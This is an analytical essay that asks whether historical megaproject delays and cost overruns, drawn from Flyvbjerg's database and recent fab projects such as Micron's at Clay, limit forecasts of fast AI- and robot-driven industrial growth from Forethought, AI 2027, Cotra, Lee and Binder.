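# Do megaproject overruns constrain forecasts of AI-driven physical buildout?

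## The forecast and the historical record it meets

AI models run on chips, which are made in specialised factories called fabs and housed in data centres. Both the fabs and the data centres use large amounts of electricity. Some forecasters expect that AI systems able to do all human cognitive work would soon take over this industrial base and multiply it, in some forecasts within a year or two. But large industrial projects have usually taken years and finished later than their builders promised.

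Some people think that history all but rules out a fast buildout. Others think cheap machine labour would change construction so thoroughly that the record of human crews is a poor guide. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the forecasters expect AI to build and how companies build such things now.

### The chip loop and the robot loop

In the chip loop, AI helps to build chip factories (fabs) and chips, and the chips run more AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a complete version in which robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and operate the fabs. AI could also improve through better software or better chip designs, which the essay treats as separate loops. Neither depends on new fabs, so evidence about slow construction has little bearing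 on them.

A working chip loop needs far more than fabs. Fabs rely on toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a modern fab needs around five million gallons of water a day, up to as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, an international airport within reach and nearby land for suppliers. The loop also needs power plants to supply the fabs and data centres, and mines and refineries to supply the metals and other materials for all of these facilities and their equipment.

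In the robot loop, robots build factories that make more robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, describes what one such factory requires today. The production line matters more than the building, because it requires installing and qualifying precision equipment, developing the process and training the staff. The factory also needs parts. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful, but the 20 to 40 reducers in each humanoid robot are the parts most likely to run short. Reducers are gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human engineers and workers throughout. For the loop to run without people, robots would also have to staff the reducer plants and the steel mills and mines that supply them.

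The loops overlap because robots need chips and the complete chip loop needs robots. Both loops also need metal and electricity, so a long wait for new power plants would slow them both.

### The life of one large project

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) defines a megaproject as a venture that typically costs a billion dollars or more and takes many years to develop and build. A semiconductor factory, or fab, clearly fits this definition. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab costs about $10 billion. The memory-chip maker Micron is building one at Clay, near Syracuse, New York, and has so far completed the early stages.

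During planning, the owner chooses a site, designs the plant, raises the money and publishes dates. Micron (2022) announced the Clay project in October 2022 as an investment of up to $100 billion. Bloomberg (2022), citing the company's statement, reported that site preparation would start in 2023 and construction in 2024, and that output would rise in the latter half of the decade in line with industry demand. A company that expects demand to grow gradually has little reason to build as fast as it can, so the schedules of real plants are partly commercial choices.

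Fabs need unusual permits because they use so many specialised chemicals and gases, as VerWey points out. Micron broke ground at Clay in January 2026, after what Micron (2026) described as a rigorous environmental review and the necessary approvals. Construction Dive, a trade publication, reported that the project's final environmental impact report had moved the opening of the first fab from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. To explain the delay, Micron pointed to the experience of other new American fabs, and the county executive blamed longer construction cycles and labour shortages rather than the permits. Micron was meanwhile speeding up another plant, in Idaho.

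The builder has to order equipment well before the building is ready. Lead time is the time from ordering something to receiving it, including the wait in the supplier's queue. A machine that takes three months to make has a lead time of two years if the maker already has 21 months of orders to fill. Austin Commercial (2026), a construction firm with a long history in fabs, lists cleanroom systems, gas and chemical systems, electrical equipment and specialised tools as things to buy early. But according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, too many recent projects have received important mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems late, even where the builders ordered well ahead and the suppliers confirmed the orders.

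Crews poured the first concrete at Clay in July 2026 (Obando, 2026, *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab*), but much work remains. According to Intel, a typical fab takes three to five years and 6,000 construction workers to build, and ends up holding about 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. VerWey puts the building shell at 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost.

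Installation begins when the tools arrive. Each tool can cost from $10 million to $400 million, according to *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness* by ABM, a company that services semiconductor plants. VerWey notes that one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines travels in 40 freight containers.

Crews then test that the machines and their supporting systems work, a stage called commissioning. A research centre in Albany had reached this stage with a new ASML machine by the end of November 2026. *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) reports that in the first runs, the machine's light exposed the coating on a wafer. The centre still has to qualify the machine before its partners can test their own processes on it, and a pattern that prints well in a trial has to survive the many later steps that turn a wafer into chips.

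The ramp is the period after first production in which a plant works up to its planned volume and quality. For a fab, quality largely means yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States. By July 2026, its first Arizona fab was ramping and already adding to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

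TSMC started other fabs before that one was finished. Chen reported that equipment would begin moving into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and that site preparation for the fourth had begun. A builder with enough money, labour and equipment can run many projects at once, so long construction times delay the first output but don't determine how many plants can open each year after that. The delay matters more when the products of the first plants are needed to help build the later ones.

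### Durations and overruns

Duration is the time a project actually took between two stated events, and the choice of events can change the figure by years. If Micron's first fab at Clay opens in the third quarter of 2030, as the company now plans, it will have taken nearly eight years from the announcement, about four and a half from the groundbreaking, and about four from the first concrete.

Writers on different industries measure build times differently. VerWey times fabs from the start of construction to the start of production, and warns that this leaves out permits and other preparation. Flyvbjerg's figures for dams run from the decision to build until the dam operates. For Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, Denain and Rivière count from groundbreaking to trial production. The choice of endpoint matters as much as the choice of start. Micron expects its first wafers from Clay in 2030,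 but the fab may not make chips in volume until well after that.

Schedule overrun compares the duration with a plan:

overrun = (actual duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration

A schedule overrun depends on the planned time as much as the actual time. If a builder promises a factory in 24 months and finishes it in 36, the overrun is 12 ÷ 24, or 50 percent. If the builder had promised 36 months, the same factory would have had no overrun. A rival who promised 12 months and took 18 would also have a 50 percent overrun, despite building twice as fast.

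Plans also change. Obando reported that the first concrete at Clay was poured more than a quarter ahead of the original schedule. But the 2022 announcement had construction starting in 2024, so the "original" schedule must be a later one. The project was roughly two years behind the 2022 plan when the concrete was poured.

A project can be delayed by a late start or by slower construction, and Micron's second fab in Clay faces both. According to Construction Dive, Micron once expected to build it between 2028 and 2030, but the revised dates run from the last quarter of 2030 to the last quarter of 2033. The start has slipped by two years or more, and the planned construction time has grown from roughly two years to three.

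### Human crews and human planners

Flyvbjerg sums up the record of megaprojects as "over budget, over time, over and over again". Dams, for example, took 45 percent longer than planned on average, according to preliminary figures from an Oxford database.

Many of the causes on Flyvbjerg's list are human. Planners are too optimistic, and they treat their project as unique instead of learning from others. The people in charge often lack deep experience in the field and are replaced repeatedly during the project. Owners commit early to one concept and then change its scope. Other causes, such as long planning horizons, complicated interfaces and rare events with very bad outcomes, have less to do with anyone's failings.

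In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that labour has also held industry back in a more basic way, because firms can make more machines but cannot manufacture the workers to run them. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects that limit to disappear once AI can control robots well enough to do the work. Projects have run late for decades, but people planned and built them, and the forecasts concern a world in which machines do both. It is an open question how much replacing people would shorten projects and reduce delays.

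Applying the record unchanged would be a mistake. The county executive's explanation for Clay included a shortage of labour, and McKinsey describes the same shortage across American fab construction, from earthwork specialists to electricians. Plentiful robot builders would relieve it. Overrun percentages carry over even less well than durations, because they compare results with human estimates. An AI planner might make more accurate estimates and build no faster, or miss an ambitious target and still build much faster than anyone has before. Adding the dams' 45 percent overrun to a two-year forecast gives 2.9 years, which would still be a very fast industrial buildout. A sceptic's case that the record rules one out therefore has to rest on durations and the reasons for them.

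Discarding the record because machines will do the work would be just as wrong. More robots at a building site would not speed up a permit or shorten the queue at a toolmaker that has not yet expanded. Existing industry, with its present crews and order books, would also have to build the first automated factories. Writers who take fast growth seriously allow for some of these delays. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time. Denain and Rivière hold that robot output cannot grow much above current trends until new factories open. Forethought gives chip production the longest lag of its three feedback loops because new fabs take years to build, though it adds that AI-driven progress might shorten the lags. How much they could shrink depends on what causes them, which differs between a fab and a mine.

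## Stating the forecast so that it can be checked

A claim such as "AI will close the supply loop in a year or two", meaning that the loop will run without human labour, is too vague to check. It leaves out when the year or two begins, how much of the loop must run without people, and how many chips or robots it must produce. Without those details, nobody can compare the forecast with the record of real plants.

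### The start, the finish and the scale

Forecasters measure the time to a physical buildout from different events. Some count from the first AI that can do any remote job, and others from the first AI that can steer a robot as well as people move their own bodies. These could arrive years apart. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December 2027. By the end of 2028, factories are making a million new robots a month, 12 months after superintelligence but 21 months after the programming AI.

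Other forecasters count from today, so their figures include the time until the AI arrives, and anyone can check them against the calendar. A forecast that starts when superintelligence arrives can't be tested until then, and it wouldn't be wrong if superintelligence came ten years later than expected.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, gives a strict definition of the forecast's endpoint in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee published by the magazine Asterisk. She calls AI self-sufficient when AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number even if every human died. They would need control of the power plants, mines, fabs and robots, and they would have to handle surprises as well as routine work.

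Cotra expects this milestone to come late and suggests easier ones. One is an AI population that needs only a thousand people, all doing unskilled work while wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Her opponent, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, thinks a society run that way would need tens of millions of people, because many awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needs material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number over time. This count would be a better test than a single milestone because it could show progress each year.

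A forecaster also has to say how far back through the supply chain the automated loop extends. Forethought notes that automating the final assembly of a fab involves a shorter lag than automating the machines that make the machines that make lithography tools. If a fab runs without people but buys tools made by human workers, the loop is only partly closed.

Scale can matter more than the growth rate. Lee thinks that once someone has a working robot with all the characteristics of a human body, it will take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million in that time takes just over 13 doublings, or one every 9 to 18 months. A forecast of yearly doubling from the same starting point would sound far more radical, though it would be much the same forecast. It also matters whether the forecast counts robots made or robots at work.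 Lee worries about a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has ground down, and a million of those would be worth little.

A checkable version of the forecast might read: "Within 24 months of the first AI system that can do any remote job for less than a human's wage, the world's fabs will process twice as many wafers a month as on the day that system appeared, with fewer than 1,000 people working in them." The numbers are examples. The forecast combines two predictions, one about output and one about staff, and either could come true without the other.

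### Four different claims

People who talk about AI and industry often run together four claims:

1. Existing plants run without people.
2. Capacity expands, because new or converted plants start producing.
3. Output doubles for the first time, measured against the whole industry or economy as it stood at the start.
4. Output keeps doubling at a steady rate.

Construction delays hardly affect the claim that existing plants will run without people, because the buildings, tools and power lines are already there and only need to be fitted with robots and control systems. Build times matter only if today's factories can't make the millions of robots that replacing the staff might take, because someone would then have to build more robot factories first.

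Expansion is different because a new plant produces nothing until crews finish it, however many others the owner starts at the same time. Converting an old factory shortens the wait by skipping some of the construction, and plants already being built when the forecast period begins will open early in that period.

A first doubling of output can come from existing plants as well as new ones. If better management raises the output of existing plants by half, new plants have to supply only half of the increase. The amount of slack varies by industry. A factory that works one shift a day could in principle triple its hours, while a plant that already runs day and night has much less to gain.

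A forecast of steady doubling is the most demanding kind. Suppose output doubles every year and a plant takes three years to build. The plants that open this year have to match all existing capacity, but work on them began three years ago, when the economy was an eighth of its present size. That economy had to start plants with eight times its own capacity in a single year. If plants took one year to build, an economy would only have to start plants with twice its capacity each year. Growth this fast therefore requires either short build times or a huge commitment of resources to unfinished plants.

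One doubling is also poor evidence of a steady rate, because it might come from converting car factories, and each factory can be converted only once. To check the rate, an observer would need to see several doublings in a row, with the later ones coming from plants the new machines had helped build.

The four claims needn't come true in the order listed. Output could double several times while people still do all the physical work, and some forecasters expect this.

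### Tenfold output, then a doubling a year

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, divides the growth of physical industry into three stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phones or other sensors they wear, advises them as they work, improves the process across whole factories and coordinates large projects. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures.

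The forecast is that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation might triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The manual workforce might also double as office workers lose their jobs and move into physical work. The product of these factors is 12, rounded to about 10.

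The multiplication probably overstates the gain. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better workers and machines, in which case the estimate counts some of the same advantage twice. The estimate also fits some industries badly. In the Asterisk debate, Lee asks whether a fab would run dramatically faster if its owner replaced the people. Cotra expects some effect but thinks the main gain would come from producing chips on a larger scale. That would require building more fabs. Davidson and Hadshar give no date for the tenfold rise. They think AI direction could spread quite quickly in principle, but that human adaptability and regulation would determine the pace.

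Forethought does give a speed for the robot stage, estimating that the number of robots in the world could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines. The most recent doubling took six years. The main calculation compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturing produced a little under half the value of its physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce the equivalent of itself. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four.

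This calculation measures how much factories produce, not how long the next one takes to build. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they treat the effect as small because very ambitious factories have opened in less than a year when people really tried. That assumption may be fair for a car plant, but it is much harder to defend for a fab, which Intel says typically takes three to five years to build.

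They also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads the cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in a year, they have to earn back the cost of new factories in a year too, so each robot's price has to include ten times as much of that cost. Building in a hurry also costs more. Doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years.

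Those corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour in the robot's production brings it back to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. The note's main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, but its appendix supports a slower one. The appendix ends with "on the order of a few years", and mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

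After that, they expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper to produce. They think the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, their figure for the economy as a whole, and the number of robots initially doubles every year. The first three doublings would then take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. Construction would have to speed up along with everything else. If a factory took a year to build while output doubled every three months, the economy would be 16 times larger when the factory opened than when construction began.

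They suggest doubling times of days or weeks as an upper limit on speed, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*. These breeding rates show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are little help in predicting how fast an economy that starts with today's fabs and mines could grow.

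### Why factories would start more slowly than software

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to begin after AI has started to improve itself rapidly, and to be slower at first. Physical work is harder to automate because the tasks vary more and there is less data on how people do them. Office work produces documents, meeting notes and screen recordings, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Robot technology also improves more slowly. By their estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, but robots take between one and four years. And a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of robots even if it had a perfect design.

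Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives rough figures for the delays. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. New chip technology takes longer to have an effect because chipmakers need months to introduce it in their fabs and many more to make a useful number of chips. Both delays are shorter than the years it takes to build new fabs.

Whether present fab build times still apply when the chip loop starts depends on what happens in software first. In one of the scenarios Forethought finds fairly plausible, better software and chip designs are not enough to accelerate AI progress, so growth depends on building more fabs and starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. In another, a burst of software progress within months improves technology so much that new fabs take far less time to build. A sceptic who points to present build times has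 a strong case in the first scenario and a much weaker one in the second.

Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought estimates about an 80 percent chance that the chip production loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. This is not a forecast of doubling within any particular time, because the acceleration could begin from a slow start.

### A million robots a month

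AI 2027 gives much more definite dates. In the version where AI companies keep racing, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 and waive most regulations there. Displaced office workers move to the zones, where a superintelligent AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI Futures Project adds that the zones would take about a year to double their output if they were truly autonomous, but that they double it faster because they can trade with the rest of the economy.

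The "if" matters because in 2028 the zones still depend on human workers and outside goods. The AI can do without people only later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts that point as early as 2030, at least two years after superintelligence arrives in the story.

The rapid start depends on converting existing factories, as the United States did in the Second World War when car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks. AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligent managers could make the switch about five times faster. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the fivefold figure was a guess. He reasoned that the best industrialists already work much faster than other very good ones, which suggests that humans are far from the maximum possible speed. He argued that if Elon Musk can build up an industry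 twice as fast as his rivals, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. When the interviewer asked how much regulation and slow adoption would delay things, he said "enormously" and gave this as the reason "it takes a whole year".

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. With nearly unlimited money and government support, the factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the request. Alexander presents the scenario as shortening that three-year wartime transition to one year. He is himself sceptical of this, though he says his objections rest only on "vague heuristics".

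Willow Run is decent evidence that a determined country can expand production quickly when it has an established manufacturer to build on. It is weak evidence about how long output could keep doubling, because bombers can't build more bomber factories. On that question, the AI Futures Project points out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and the project estimates from the weight of the Empire State Building that the plant weighs well under a million tons. But the comparison leaves out the other plants that supply much of a car's weight as metal and parts, and a ton of car body is far easier to make than a ton of precision machinery.

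A million robots a month would also be a very large increase. Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of reducers now limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, although the robots in AI 2027 include many kinds besides humanoids.

The forecasters have since changed when they expect the clock to start. Kokotajlo's median date for rapid AI self-improvement had already moved to 2028 by the time AI 2027 appeared. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

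The AI Futures Project has not become much more cautious about physical growth. Its second scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours reports that the scenario's economy is still growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, doubling in under 14 months, and that governments cap growth at one doubling a year. Growth that fast, without superintelligence and under a deal meant to slow things down, suggests that the group still considers yearly doubling realistic.

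### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. His median is 50 years. Both forecasts count from today, so their disagreement covers when capable AI and robots will arrive as well as how long it will take to build everything.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee concerns robots. Cotra believes today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their control software is poor, and that AI progress would fix this. She also expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, and doesn't rule out a shortcut through tiny self-replicating machines that superintelligent AI might design. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too, especially hands, batteries and durability. He cites the delivery robots he saw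 at George Mason University six years earlier, which worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough but still aren't everywhere. Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether AI could pick up the unwritten know-how of fab workers.

Neither forecast includes a doubling time. Cotra's definition requires the AI population to keep growing without human help, but a population that grew by one percent a year would qualify.

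Cotra and Lee agree on several things to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids that companies make, and the share of work that machines have taken over at chipmakers and power plants. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He regards humanoids as the best indicator because he expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and leave the rest to a person. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were still few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would count specialised robots as progress too, as long as machines keep taking over more of the chain.

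### Which forecasts mean one to two years

The table sorts these forecasts by the four claims. It also includes Binder, who expects a fully automated economy to double roughly every year.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Existing plants run without people | Capacity expands | Output first doubles | Output keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, *The Industrial Explosion* | When AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies | Starting assumption | No date | About a year, for robots; no date for tenfold output under AI direction | About a year or "a few years" at first, then faster |
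| Forethought, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* | When AI and robots do all the work of chip production | Starting assumption; the last loop to reach it | Years, for new fabs | No date | Likely to accelerate; no rate |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, in December 2027 | As early as 2030 | One year, to a million robots a month | No date for the whole economy | About a year if autonomous, less with trade |
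| Binder | When AI can do human cognitive work | Starting assumption for the steady rate | A few years, to tens of millions of robots; about four years to double electricity generation | Several years | About a year |
| Cotra | Today | More likely than not within 10 years | By the same date, at any rate | No forecast | No forecast |
| Lee | Today | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 | By the same date, at any rate | No forecast | No forecast |

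Only the AI Futures Project forecasts a large physical expansion within one to two years of a definite event, and people still do much of the work in that expansion. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure, like Binder's, is a growth rate for machines that already reproduce without human labour, not an estimate of how soon such machines will exist. None of these forecasters expects machines to reproduce without human labour within a year or two of today, and even in AI 2027 this takes at least two years from superintelligence. Because that scenario begins by converting car factories, the time it takes to build new fabs and mines is a weaker objection to its first million robots a month than to the yearly doublings it forecasts afterwards.

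## Choosing past projects and reading overrun figures

The result of comparing a buildout forecast with history depends heavily on which past projects are used. Solar farms have, on average, cost almost exactly what their builders planned, while nuclear plants have cost more than twice as much as planned. Chip and robot factories that run without people have no record yet, so every comparison has to use other kinds of projects.

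### Flyvbjerg's 16,000 projects

The best-known overrun figures come from one database. Bent Flyvbjerg and his team started it with 258 transport projects, which they spent five years collecting. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner present the results in their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which Friedemann quotes at length in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. By 2023 the database held more than 16,000 projects of 25 types from 136 countries. The projects go back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of the book. The book's list of types prone to extreme overruns includes mines, dams and oil projects, but no factories.

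The team compares each project's outcome with the last estimate decision-makers had before giving final approval, and leaves inflation out of the cost figures. Flyvbjerg and Gardner therefore call the results conservative. They write that the overruns would sometimes be several times higher if they were measured from an early business case and included inflation.

In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner says that a little under half of projects come in on budget, 8.5 percent come in on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also deliver the promised benefits. By subtraction, roughly 40 percent of projects stay on budget but finish late. These percentages don't show how late those projects finish, so a forecaster can't use them to decide how much time to add.

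The 0.5 percent figure is a poor guide to factories. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, explains that Flyvbjerg's team measures benefits by demand in the first year of operation, such as the number of vehicles on a new road. Flyvbjerg defends this by arguing that projects with a weak first year tend to stay weak. That may be true of railways, but a new fab normally produces little in its first year because it is still ramping up production.

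Percival reports in *When IT Projects Go Wild* that 5,360 of the 11,011 projects used in a later study were IT projects. If the full database has a similar mix, its overall averages describe software about as much as construction.

The figures for individual project types are more useful. *How big energy projects get done* gives average cost overruns of 1 percent for solar power, 8 percent for transmission lines, 13 percent for wind, 16 percent for fossil fuel plants, 75 percent for hydroelectric dams and 120 percent for nuclear plants. Nuclear waste storage has the highest average in the book, at 238 percent. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, while a nuclear plant has many custom parts that must all work together before it produces anything. By that reasoning, a company building its fiftieth copy of a robot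 factory could expect an overrun closer to solar power's than a company building its first could.

The database includes only finished projects, so it still left out the long-delayed Vogtle nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia when *How big energy projects get done* appeared. Abandoned projects never enter it, so the true record is probably somewhat worse than the published one.

### Delays are smaller than cost overruns

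Most published results are about cost overruns, which are a poor substitute for schedule overruns. Flyvbjerg cites a study of major construction projects in which each extra year of construction was associated with about 4.6 percentage points of extra cost overrun. At that rate, a nuclear plant would have to run 26 years late for delay alone to explain a 120 percent cost overrun.

Where researchers have measured both cost and schedule overruns, the schedule figure is usually much lower. The UK's National Infrastructure Commission has published results for two common nuclear reactor designs. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2019) estimated the risks of building nuclear waste stores. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) examined 1,471 IT projects and gave separate figures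 for the worst sixth.

| Projects | Measure | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear power plants | Average | 120% | 65% | Friedemann |
| Pressurised-water reactors | Average | 95% | 61% | National Infrastructure Commission |
| Pressurised-water reactors | Median | 47% | 40% | National Infrastructure Commission |
| Boiling-water reactors | Average | 179% | 63% | National Infrastructure Commission |
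| Projects comparable to nuclear waste stores | Level that one in five exceeds | 202% | 104% | Budzier and colleagues |
| Worst sixth of IT projects | Average | 200% | Almost 70% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |

The two reactor designs show that cost overruns can be a poor guide to delays. Boiling-water reactors had almost twice the average cost overrun of pressurised-water reactors, but their schedule overruns were practically the same. A sceptic who used the 179 percent cost overrun to estimate delay would turn a five-year plan into 14 years, while the schedule overrun gives just over eight.

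But schedule overruns are still large. About 95 percent of the pressurised-water reactors finished late, and half of them took at least 40 percent longer than planned.

### What fat tails do to an average

A few extreme overruns can make an average almost meaningless. Suppose 99 of 100 projects run 20 percent over and one runs 2,000 percent over. The average overrun is about 40 percent, although no project came near that figure. If the researcher adds another 100 projects that all ran 20 percent over, the average drops to about 30 percent, only because the second batch happened to include no extreme overrun.

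A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average in this way. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, which first appeared online in July 2025, compared the tails of 23 project types. They fitted a Pareto distribution, a formula in which one number, alpha (α), sets how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer. Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its estimated cost, and let m be the point where the tail begins. Then, within the tail:

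probability that X is greater than x = (m ÷ x)^α

With an alpha of 2, doubling the size of an outcome makes it four times rarer. With an alpha of 1, doubling the size makes it only twice as rare, so the very largest outcomes contribute as much to the total as the moderately large ones, however far out one looks. The sum never settles down. The average within the tail is

α × m ÷ (α − 1)

if alpha is above 1, and infinite otherwise. When alpha is 3, the average is 1.5 times m. It rises to 6 times m at an alpha of 1.2 and 11 times m at 1.1, so near 1 even a slight error in alpha changes the average enormously. For any alpha of 2 or below, the variance is infinite, which means that sample averages converge slowly and remain at the mercy of the next extreme case.

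IT was the only type with an alpha of 1 or less. Percival reports 0.92. Most IT projects in the study stayed within budget, but 18 percent ran more than 50 percent over, and those averaged an overrun of 453 percent. With an alpha that low, the 453 percent describes only this sample, and a larger one would probably contain worse overruns and give a higher figure. The other 22 types, including nuclear power, at least have a long-run average cost overrun.

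*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of 5,392 IT projects, traced extreme overruns to chain reactions, in which a problem in one component of a system spreads to others that depend on it. It found that part of the tail of the cost overrun distribution was so fat that no average cost overrun for IT projects can be calculated. For delays, Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite Little's analysis of one company's 106 software projects, where projects took twice as long as estimated on average. Little concluded that the ratio of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail but a finite average.

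Extreme delays matter most to an AI forecast when every facility must be finished before production can start. If a country starts 100 similar robot factories, one that opens ten years late hardly affects total output, and the median delay is a good guide. But if the loop needs ten different facilities to run, it can't start until the slowest one is finished. Suppose each of the ten independently has a one in five chance of taking more than twice its planned time. The chance that at least one does so is 89 percent.

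The same logic applies inside a single project, which can't finish until its last essential activity does. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) uses this idea to derive a formula in which the typical delay rises with the number of activities raised to the power 0.2, so a project would need 32 times as many activities for the delay to double. The delay also depends on the length of the longest activity. Because the distribution of delays depends on general features of a schedule, the formula gives some support for using similar projects as a guide to one another.

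### The fight over Flyvbjerg's data

In 2018, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called Flyvbjerg's research on transport projects "fake news" and a collection of myths. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) quoted their objections and answered them in language nearly as heated. The argument was about cost, but much of it also applies to schedules.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build could inflate them. They recommended using the budget in the construction contract, which is set later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the question. Measuring from the contract budget shows how well the builder performed, while measuring from the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the project had good information.

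Flyvbjerg's side has the better case on this point, at least for judging AI forecasts. A prediction that robots will build a fab in a year comes long before anyone has signed a contract or even drawn up a design. Overruns measured from the contract would correct it too little. Even overruns measured from the decision to build may correct it too little, because the owner has normally spent years on planning by then.

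The critics also said that the original 258 projects were not representative and that the study should have included 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had said in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative. They believe the bias makes overruns look too small, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of disastrous projects have reason to hide theirs. They also rejected the figure of 383, because the size of a sample matters far more than the size of the population it comes from.

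The reply settles the question of the 383. It is weaker on representativeness, because statistical significance doesn't show that a sample resembles the projects outside it. The reasons for expecting a conservative bias are plausible, but other researchers can't easily test them. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted the data made public. Flyvbjerg's team agreed in principle but said that their sources often insist on confidentiality.

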